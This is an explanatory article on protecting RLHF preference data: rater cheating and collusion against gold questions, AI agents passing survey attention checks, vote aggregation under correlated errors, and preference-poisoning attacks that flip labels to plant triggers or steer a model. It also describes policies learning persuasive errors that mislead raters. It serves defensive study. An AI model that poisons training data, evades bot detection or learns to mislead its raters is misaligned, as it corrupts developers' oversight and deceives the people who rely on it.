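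An AI will also judge a pair with an obvious winner correctly, so a rater who copies a good chatbot's answers could pass every gold question. Developers can add pairs that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right, but they will have to replace these pairs as the chatbots improve.

Reusing gold questions also lets workers identify them by comparing the questions they see. If 300 raters each see 20 gold questions from a pool of 100, each question appears 60 times on average, while an ordinary preference pair may appear only once or twice. Checco, Bates and Demartini simulated this kind of collusion in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), using 29,594 judgements by 336 workers. Colluding workers who answered carefully only when a question was probably gold, and guessed otherwise, soon had nearly normal accuracy on the gold questions and could earn up to five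 times as much per hour.

That is the worst case, because it assumes that colluders ignore all the ordinary work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) reports that workers who knew the likely gold questions spent more time on them without neglecting the rest, so overall quality rose. Even so, the employer could no longer use the gold scores to judge how carefully those workers did everything else.

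A larger pool of gold questions slows recognition but is expensive. In the simulation, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added 54% to the cost of labelling. Always showing the least-used question made no significant difference, because the pool was still small. If each question is used only once, colluders can't spot it by repetition. The questions still need to differ substantially from one another, because the researchers found that colluders could recognise some automatically generated variants.

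With preference data, a simpler way to get test questions that look like ordinary work is to use the ordinary work itself. Liu and colleagues note that a company can draw its test sample at random from pairs that raters have already labelled. An expert then has to judge each sampled pair, but workers can't spot the test questions because the company chooses them after the workers have finished.

### Whether a policy can affect gold questions

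A policy that only writes answers has no access to the rater's screen, so it cannot identify the gold comparisons or warn anyone about them. Those comparisons can still become less useful as the policy changes.

Gold pairs made from a two-month-old model's answers start to look different from the other pairs if training has since made the policy's answers longer or chattier. A lazy rater can then spot them without colluding with anybody. The developer can prevent this by making gold pairs from the policy's latest answers, for example by planting a factual error in one copy of a good answer.

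Gold questions also test only for faults the developer already knows about. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study were paid more for correct verdicts but still accepted many wrong outputs. Such a rater might well recognise the planted error in 19 of 20 gold pairs. The gold score is evidence that a rater is careful, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy's newest mistakes deceive careful people.

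The answer key is more dangerous because the policy can influence it indirectly. To save money, some developers might take the "correct" answers from a majority vote or an AI judge. If the policy makes a persuasive error that fools most of the voters, that error becomes the official answer. The software then marks down the few raters who noticed it, and a bonus scheme pays those who missed it. An expert who checks sources should therefore write the key without seeing the earlier votes.

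### Agents that pass survey checks

An AI agent could also do the whole job without a human rater. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that gives each simulated respondent an age, income and education, and keeps the answers consistent with them. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, the agent attempted 20 attention checks 300 times each and made 10 errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also usually declined tasks meant to catch AIs by their unusual abilities, such as writing code in an old programming language. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* gives the cost as about five cents per response, compared with typical pay of $1.50.

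Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an AI agent that can pass one survey might not last on a survey platform. Prolific and similar companies give each participant a lasting identity, check devices, and look for odd patterns across many surveys. An agent would have to build a believable history and get past all those checks, which Westwood did not test. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply, and they then published it themselves.

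In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to AI agents, to 211 people they watched in person, and to participants from seven online sources. Five tests separated people from agents well, and none of them was an ordinary attention check. Only 2.4% of the people watched in person failed at least one of these five tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly different, and 41% among MTurk workers.

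Westwood was therefore right that attention checks no longer identify humans. Rothschild and colleagues were also right that agents had not filled the better platforms as a result. A Prolific-funded study also found few agents outside MTurk. However, Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify that finding without access to Prolific's detector (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*).

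Agents that independent experts built without seeing the survey failed the tests every time, but one whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them was never caught. This agent took 22.5 minutes to complete the survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. The researchers see this cost as protection, and advise varying the tests so that designers cannot prepare for them.

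Cheating with an AI agent could be more profitable in AI training work, where some rating accounts pay twice the roughly $17 an hour that the undetected agent cost to run. The most effective of the five tests analysed typing patterns, but rating a preference pair may involve no typing. The researchers also warn that their tests may miss people who only consult an AI, which a preference rater could do by reading its verdict on a phone and clicking.

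### Identity checks and borrowed accounts

An identity check is meant to stop one person from opening many accounts or claiming someone else's qualifications, but it reveals little about who works on the account afterwards. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook trading accounts for several platforms, including Prolific and Scale AI's Outlier. Buyers in poorer countries want accounts registered in richer ones, where the pay is higher. Some owners rent their accounts out and take half or more of the earnings.

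Undercover reporters paid $100 for an Outlier account that never arrived, so some sellers are cheating their customers. But other people showed the reporters images of foreign accounts they said they had worked on. One man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier says it verifies every contributor before work begins and uses behavioural signals to detect fraud.

The trade in accounts weakens the argument from lasting identities, because an account can keep the same name and history while its user changes. It also complicates efforts to detect bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. Someone who rents an account may still be a careful and capable rater, but the developer's risk is greatest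 when it pays for a doctor's judgement and gets someone else's.

Repeating the identity check at unpredictable times during the work would make accounts harder to rent out. For expert tasks, a short live interview would check the rater's qualifications as well as their identity. Both measures require the company to hold more sensitive information, of the kind that hackers took from Mercor.

### Monitoring, pay and permanent staff

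Behavioural monitoring is most useful for catching pasted text and impossibly fast answers. Workers for Scale AI told Eastern Eye that software could track their activity and capture screenshots, though a source said its purpose was to pay them accurately. A strict speed limit would also penalise honest raters who read fast, and monitoring doesn't help when raters have too little time.

Pay and deadlines affect whether raters can work carefully. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns less than $12 per hour worked. Among workers who had a target time for each task,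 more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks they lacked training for. A union's involvement may have attracted people with complaints to the survey, but these conditions would lead even a conscientious person to guess. Paying for the time that checking takes removes that reason to guess, but raters may still be tempted to earn the same money faster by using an AI.

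A bonus tied to gold questions gives raters a reason to use the extra time. In the example above, careful work raised the chance of passing from 16% to 98%, so a $10 bonus makes careful work worth about $8 more than guessing half the time. A rater gains from being careful if they would do the extra work for less than that. Liu and colleagues show that the company's shortfall from the ideal result shrinks only slowly as it adds gold questions, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for $n$ questions, because raters adjust their effort to the test. Going from 25 to 100 questions would remove a little over half of the remaining shortfall.

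Gold questions also expose crude sabotage. Someone who always picks the worse answer gets nearly all of them wrong and stands out more than someone who guesses. But the bonus can make copying an AI more attractive, since the copier earns it with almost no effort. A developer who introduces a bonus also needs the comparison with AI labels, or gold questions that chatbots get wrong.

Long-term employment gives raters a job they could lose by cheating, and lets the employer train them, meet them and compare their work over months. It would also make renting out an account harder. Checco and colleagues add that a smaller group of regular workers makes collusion less effective, because fewer gold questions have to be repeated. They also mention that a few people then dominate the data. This gives each person's habits and blind spots more influence on the reward model, and a policy can gain more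 by learning to satisfy them.

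## Combining ratings when raters err together

Suppose a developer has removed the cheats, and five careful people compare the tenant's two answers. The developer still has to turn five labels into one. The simplest rule is majority voting, which records the label that most of the raters chose. It works well when raters make different mistakes. If each of the five is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same pair:

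$$\binom{5}{3}(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 = 0.163$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. But if the invented statute in answer B is convincing enough to mislead 60% of careful readers, the same calculation gives the vote an error rate of about 68%, even though the raters still decide alone. The vote is then wrong more often than a single rater would be, and adding raters raises its error rate further.

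| Raters | Wrong majority if each errs 30% of the time | Wrong majority if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 15 | 5% | 79% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

An error rate of 60% is realistic for persuasive wrong answers. Wen and colleagues measured rates of 41% before training the model on the specific task and 65% after. If every wrong output were equally misleading, a majority vote of five raters would have accepted 33% of the wrong outputs before training and 77% after.

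Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 10% of pairs are misleading in this way and the rest are ordinary. Going from five raters to 25 lowers the vote's overall error rate from 22% to 10%, but it raises the misleading pairs' share of the errors from about a third to 84%. The extra raters remove most of the harmless random errors and leave the ones that reward the policy for misleading people.

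### Weighting raters by reliability

A plain vote counts an expert and a guesser equally. If the developer knew that a rater was right with probability $p$, the best weight for that rater's vote would be

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule. An independent vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by $p/(1-p)$, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the first outvotes two of the second kind but not three. A rater who guesses gets zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so the developer should count that rater's vote for the other side.

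Developers rarely know these probabilities. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates them from the ratings alone:

1. Guess the better answer in every pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the rater agrees with those guesses.
3. Guess again, using the log-odds weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The full method works with probabilities instead of firm guesses. If A has an 80% chance of being better, a rater who chose A gets 0.8 of a point. The method also estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, in case the rater misses one kind of item more often than another. Both steps require several ratings on many of the pairs, which costs the developer more than buying one rating for each.

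*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, whose error rates depended on the true label. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority voting and a simpler weighting by reliability each recovered 79.4%. Without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

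The method depends on two assumptions, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out. Each rater has to behave in the same way on every item with the same true label, and raters' errors have to be independent once the true label is fixed. Misleading answers break both. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on labelling training data automatically, quotes a guarantee for the case where the assumptions hold. If $n$ raters have an average accuracy of $\bar\alpha$ and each labels any given item with probability $q$, the average error rate is at most

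$$e^{-2nq^2(\bar\alpha - 1/2)^2}$$

For 100 raters who label everything and are right 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.03%. It gives the same figure for raters who are right 30% of the time, so the guarantee also requires average accuracy above one half. A crowd can meet this condition over a whole dataset but fail it on the pairs where the policy has found something that persuades raters.

### How Dawid–Skene marks down the rater who was right

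*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method's measure of reliability "a popularity contest for labels". For example, suppose five raters judge the same large set of pairs. In 70% of the pairs, nothing is misleading, and each rater is right 80% of the time. The other 30% contain a convincing false claim. Four raters don't check it, and each chooses the false answer 80% of the time. The fifth looks it up and is still right 80% of the time.

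| | Real accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Final Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 62% | 81% | 80% |
| The rater who checks | 80% | 67% | 62% |

The final estimates are the wrong way round, and collecting more ratings would not correct them. If the false claims were true, the four raters would be right 80% of the time on every pair, and the fifth would be right on 80% of the ordinary pairs and 20% of the rest, or 62% overall. The ratings would look exactly like the ones the developer has. They would also satisfy both of the method's assumptions, which the real situation does not, so Dawid–Skene's estimates describe this hypothetical case.

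In this example, the final labels are the same as under majority voting, and 85% of those on misleading pairs are wrong. Weights based on the raters' real accuracies would let the fifth rater and any one of the other four outvote the remaining three. This would lower the error rate on misleading pairs to 53% but raise it on ordinary pairs from 6% to 12%. Even correct weights are a compromise here, because each rater gets a single weight, although the four are reliable on ordinary pairs and unreliable on misleading ones.

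The estimates do more damage if a vendor also uses them to decide who gets work. The vendor would drop the fifth rater first, and the remaining four would then agree with one another more than before.

### How far errors overlap in practice

The most detailed measurements come from panels of language models, whose votes are cheap to collect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as correct. If $k$ voters' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

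$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise the figure above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

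Human annotators' errors overlapped less than the models' did. On three datasets of this kind, Kohli puts the effective number of votes at 4.0 to 5.8 for the annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human figures are probably too optimistic as a guide to how raters would do against a policy trained on their feedback. The human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most annotators made counted as correct, and nobody had trained a model to write sentences that would mislead them.

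Choosing more accurate judges does not necessarily make their errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges based on small open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate at picking the better answer but were equivalent to only 1.4 votes. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard the items were for the small models hardly changed the correlation among the frontier models' errors, and the cause of that correlation is unknown.

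Some methods account for shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the links between judges directly, so votes that usually agree no longer count as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues score each decision by the number of judges who support it, discounted for the correlation between their errors. Four supporters with independent errors score 2.0. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they score 1.26, less than two independent supporters (1.41). The developer can then train only on the highest-scoring pairs.

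This discount lowers the developer's confidence in a label but, in this scheme, never changes which answer wins. The developer also needs some trusted labels to measure the correlation, because an error that everyone shares looks like agreement. A low average correlation does not prove safety. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

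### Malicious workers who are usually honest

Research on crowdsourcing attacks studies how a few dishonest workers can corrupt the combined labels. Workers who contradict everyone else do little damage under Dawid–Skene, which soon gives them little weight. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, therefore simulated workers who agree with the crowd where their votes can't change the result, which earns them high reliability scores, and lie where they can. To measure the worst case, the researchers assumed that the attacker could see all the honest labels.

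One test used 2,134 photographs that 64 real workers had sorted into genuine and posed smiles. Two malicious workers, each labelling 250 photographs, changed more than 10% of the final labels. When 27% of the workers were malicious, they changed nearly half. The same share of malicious workers changed no more than about 2% of the labels in a collection of tweets that had 20 honest labels each. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) notes that these figures count all changed labels, including any that may have been wrong before the attack.

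Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, found the same weakness in numerical ratings. The methods they attacked give more weight to workers whose numbers are close to the combined estimate, and the malicious workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones. When workers scored the emotion in a text from −100 to 100, an attack by 10% of them produced an average squared error of 93.69, equivalent to about 10 points on the scale.

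One proposed defence sorts the workers by the number they gave for an item, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. A small number of extreme ratings can then affect only the outer groups. A second defence removes the workers who have the most influence on the estimates. It worked better, but it assumes that the developer knows an attack is under way and how many workers are involved. Honest workers were the majority on every targeted item in all the tests, but with 30% malicious workers, the median method still had an average squared error of 14.57 on a set of weather forecasts.

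Both defences could backfire when honest raters share an error. If most raters overrate the answer with the invented statute, the median will usually be one of the inflated scores. The rater who checked the statute gives an unusually low score, which may move the average more than anyone else's. The second defence could then mistake that rater for an attacker and remove them.

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight ways of combining labels. When malicious workers answered every item wrongly, Dawid–Skene was among the most robust methods. When they lied only about selected items and answered the rest correctly, Dawid–Skene was among the weakest on the selected items. Overall accuracy rose as more of these attackers joined, because most of their answers were correct. Attacks did less damage where each item had more labels.

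A persuasive policy can cause something close to that second attack without any attackers. Honest raters judge most pairs correctly, earn high reliability scores, and choose the wrong answer on the few pairs that mislead them. Software that uses only the labels cannot distinguish them from workers who lie selectively. Adding raters helps against attackers by outnumbering them, but it does not help here because the additional raters read the same misleading answers.

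It is also possible to estimate reliability when every rater judges different pairs. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{rater } k \text{ prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

The method learns each rater's trust value together with the reward. A positive value means the rater agrees with the reward model, a value near zero means the rater's labels are noise, and a negative value reverses the labels. Changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data cannot determine which version is right. The method chooses between them by starting with equal trust and no reward differences, which lets the majority determine the signs.

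In simulations with three reliable raters and one who always preferred the worse option, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three who always preferred the worse option, it found the wrong direction in all 200, treating the three as reliable and reversing the reliable rater's labels. Hosseini and colleagues describe the method as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

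### Raters who lie to steer the model

Some raters are careful and competent but want the finished model to suit them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if raters can never get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

Ordinary RLHF fails this test because it adds preferences together, which rewards exaggeration. In an example adapted from the paper, one rater cares only about warmth and another only about precision. Training can produce model A, which scores 0.5 on both, or model B, which scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on precision. If both raters are truthful, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so training produces A. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike precision as much as they like warmth, A appears to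 be worth 0 to that rater and 0.5 in total, so training produces B. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the real total from 1 to 0.75.

In the worst case, one such rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody really cares about. Complete protection can also lead to poor results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with $k$ raters can, in the worst case, deliver as little as $1/k$ of the greatest possible total benefit. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a method nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of method can ignore what almost everyone wants.

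The paper therefore proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model to each rater's labels, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features such as warmth. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If five raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, both the mean and the median are 0.4. If the last rater instead claims a weight of 10, the mean rises to 2.28 but the median stays at 0.4.

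With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that the rater's comparisons cover the features well. If all raters report truthfully, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of the order of

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$$

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the price of using a median instead of a mean, since a median ignores how strongly a minority feels. The second reflects errors in each rater's separate model. To keep it constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer would need four times as many comparisons from each of them.

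The guarantee also requires that a policy can vary each feature independently. Language models don't fully meet this condition, because more detailed answers are usually longer. The main obstacle, though, is that a rater who believes a false claim is reporting their preference honestly. Suppose three of five raters have learned to like confident citations and give them a weight of 0.8, while the two who check the citations give −0.5. The mean weight is 0.28 and the median is 0.8, so using the median, which protects against one liar, makes the shared error almost three times as strong as using the mean.

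### Bad raters and bad items

The ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. A cheat, a malicious worker or a strategic rater corrupts a row. The methods described so far mostly compare rows with one another, and they limit the harm as long as the bad rows are a small enough share of the table. A developer can keep that share small enough by checking identities and capping how many labels any one person supplies.

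In a table of ratings with a row for each rater and a column for each answer, a policy corrupts columns. A persuasive habit in its answers can lead most raters, including honest and capable ones, to give the same wrong label. The only rows that stand out then belong to the raters it did not mislead. Replacing raters does not help, because the new raters read the same answers, and capping how many labels each rater gives does not limit how many columns the policy can affect.

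To correct a bad column, the developer needs information that is not already in the table. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a small amount can be enough. They assume that only a fraction $\alpha$ of the raters, possibly a minority, are reliable, and that the others may collude and lie in any way. The reliable raters must agree with the manager on average and make independent errors. The manager rates a small random sample of items after everyone else has finished, so the dishonest raters cannot adapt to those ratings.

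The method looks for large groups of raters who rank the items alike. The reliable raters form one such group, and there can be at most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size. The manager then uses their own ratings to decide which group to believe. When reliable raters are a minority, the problem can't be solved without the manager's ratings, because dishonest raters could copy the honest pattern of ratings but attach it to different items, and no one could tell from the table which version was real.

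The manager needs on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$ ratings, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a fraction $\beta$ of the items whose average quality is within $\varepsilon$ of the true best. This number does not grow with the size of the dataset. For the better half of the items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 200, before constants. Each rater needs to supply on the order of $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$ ratings, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of raters who are reliable, which is 2.5 million if a fifth of them are. Steinhardt and colleagues say the second number is probably higher than necessary. Their result shows that a small amount of trusted judgement can be enough in principle, but it is not a practical method.

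The idea still applies to the example with five raters. If a trusted expert judged 100 random pairs, the rater who checks claims would match the expert on about 80 and each of the others on about 62, which would reverse the Dawid–Skene ranking. Hossain and colleagues used trusted labels similarly to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules. With 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims, their selector chose plain majority voting every time. This suggests that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on trusted judgements before a more elaborate voting rule.

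Trusted ratings can expose a shared error only if some raters avoided it or the expert judges the affected pairs directly. The expert also needs better evidence than the raters had. If the invented statute also convinces the expert, the expert's ratings will favour the four raters who believed it.

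## Training a reward model on corrupted ratings

Some corrupted ratings will reach the reward model under any rule for combining ratings. The harm they do depends more on where they fall in the training data than on how many there are.

Random errors do fairly little harm. In the tenant's case, 70 of 100 careful raters prefer answer A, which puts the score difference at 0.85. If a random 10% of the labels flip, 66% of the recorded labels favour A and the difference shrinks to 0.66. If 30% flip, it shrinks to 0.32. Random flips put B ahead only if they affect more than half of the labels.

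Concentrated flips do much more harm than random ones. The intruder in the earlier example reversed 18 labels out of 10,000 and raised the weight on a law firm's name from 0 to 2.9, because all 18 were among the 40 pairs in which only one answer named the firm. If the 18 flips had been random, an average of $18 \times 40/10{,}000 = 0.07$ would have fallen among those 40 pairs, and the weight would almost always have stayed at zero.

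A real reward model would learn a weaker preference. Suppose it learns a tenth of the weight, 0.29, which is about the proportion that Hahm and colleagues' reward model learned. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of naming the firm by $e^{0.29/0.1} = e^{2.9} \approx 18$. Changing 0.18% of the labels would then take a policy from naming the firm in 1% of its answers to naming it in 15.5%.

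### Why flips add up or cancel

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) gives a simple account of this for DPO with a log-linear policy, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. Let $v$ be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, and $z$ the margin by which the policy favours the chosen answer. An honest label contributes the gradient $\beta(\sigma(z)-1)v$ and the flipped label contributes $\beta\sigma(z)v$, so

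$$g_{\text{flipped}} - g_{\text{honest}} = \beta v$$

A flipped rating's push on the policy no longer depends on the margin, so it stays the same size throughout training. The push is stronger when the two answers differ a lot, and flips add up when their differences point the same way. Ten thousand equal pushes in one direction are 10,000 times as strong as one, but with random signs they typically add up to only about 100 times one push. Random flips therefore mostly cancel, though they still weaken the preferences most raters share.

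Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared three ways of flipping 30% of the labels on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset based on Reddit. They trained a small log-linear policy on each corrupted version and measured its KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels. The divergence was 0.041 when they flipped labels at random, 0.155 when they flipped the pairs with the largest individual effects, and 0.289 when they chose pairs to steer the policy towards a particular target. KL divergence shows how far the policy moved, but it doesn't measure how much worse the policy's answers became.

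### The poisoning experiments

By 2024, several teams had shown that an attacker who controls a few labels can steer larger models too. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who flips labels, but can't change the answers, to promote or demote a chosen outcome. In a safety-training task with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the attack also affected policies trained with the reward model. In simulated control and recommendation tasks, similar success often required flipping 1% to 10% of the labels. Existing defences against poisoning barely reduced the attack's success on LLaMA-7B.

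In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RankPoison, an attack that flips selected labels so that the model writes longer answers and costs more to run. The attack lengthened answers without harming the model's safety training, so a developer who tested only for safety would have missed it. In another version, answers grew longer only when the question contained a trigger word.

The broadest comparison is Fu, Sharma and colleagues' *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models. One attack altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the model would name a certain brand, politician or political topic when its input contained a trigger. The other altered 5% of a second dataset to make the model worse on one quality, such as honesty, again only when a trigger was present. *PoisonBench* measures the first attack's success as the percentage-point increase in how often the model names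 the target, averaged over four targets.

| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2 | 13 | 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 14 | 81.9 |

Model size alone did not protect against poisoning, but larger models were not always more vulnerable. In the table, the larger Llama-2 resisted better than the smaller one. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost as if they had been trained on clean data. Some also responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, which makes searching for the original trigger less useful.

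Fu and colleagues report that the effect grows log-linearly with the poisoned share, and conclude that a small share can change behaviour dramatically. If this means the effect rises with the logarithm of the share, going from 1% to 2% adds as much as going from 2% to 4%. Removing half of the poisoned pairs would then reduce the effect by only a fixed amount, however many there were. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on interpreting reward models, cites an earlier experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a hidden trigger through DPO.

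Later work explains these results and shows that some of them understate the risk. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, calculate the fewest flips needed to produce a given reward model. When a reward model has few features, many different sets of flips produce the same model, so a smaller set can often replace a large one. The reduction is greatest when the dataset is large compared with the number of features. The number of flips in a published attack is therefore an upper limit on how many an attacker needs, and a developer who uses it as a safety threshold will set the threshold too high.

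### Assuming that at most a fraction is bad

Many defences assume that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is corrupted, without assuming which ones. The developer needs a value for $\varepsilon$ but doesn't have to guess the attacker's goal.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use this assumption for datasets collected before training begins. Their method fits the reward model by repeating two steps until the fit stops improving:

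1. Keep the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of pairs whose labels the current reward model finds most probable.
2. Refit the reward model on those pairs alone.

If the data covers some kinds of behaviour poorly, the method also keeps a set of reward models that explain the labels almost equally well. It picks the policy whose lowest score across the set is highest. This pessimism makes the method less likely to pick a policy whose high score depends on a few doubtful pairs.

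When the pairs cover every direction in the space of features, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of the order of

$$\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\;\varepsilon^{\,1-o(1)}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in the task, $d$ is the number of features, and $\xi$ measures how well the pairs cover the least-covered direction. The $o(1)$ becomes negligible as $\varepsilon$ gets small, so the bound is nearly proportional to the corrupted share. With weaker coverage, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% improves it only tenfold. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) proves the same two rates for several agents learning together.

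The nearly linear guarantee covers very little corruption in a model with many features. The theorem requires $\xi \ge 5\varepsilon$. Feature vectors have a limited length, so adding features leaves less coverage for each one. In a one-step task with $d$ features, $\xi$ cannot exceed $4/d$, so $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $0.8/d$. With 4,096 features, the width of LLaMA-7B's internal representation, the limit is 0.02%, or two pairs in 10,000. Wu and colleagues' attack on that model used 0.3%. The method might still help beyond the limit, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Mandal and colleagues tested the method only in a simulated grid world, with linear models.

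### Trimming against targeted flips

Yang and colleagues instead trim the pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, whether or not the labels look wrong. The length of $\beta v$ gives the size of this effect before training starts. A softer version retains the pairs but gives them less weight, and either version can include a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The table shows how far the policy ended up from the clean one, again with 30% of labels flipped. The column for clean labels assumes the developer knows there are no flips.

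| Training method | Clean labels | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction for random noise can amplify targeted errors. It assumes that every label had the same chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, so it replaces an observed share $p$ with $(p-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If 30% of labels flip at random, it correctly adjusts the observed 58% preference for answer A to the true 70%. But if the invented statute has misled raters and only 40% choose A, the correction lowers that share to 25%. The score difference then goes from −0.41 to −1.10, which more than doubles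 the preference for the wrong answer.

Trimming removed all the flipped pairs when the attacker chose the ones with the largest effect. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of them, and the other labels it discarded were honest. The penalty and WDPO limit the damage by restricting how much the policy changes, which does some harm even when the labels are clean. In smaller tests with 5% of labels flipped, every version with the penalty ended further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did.

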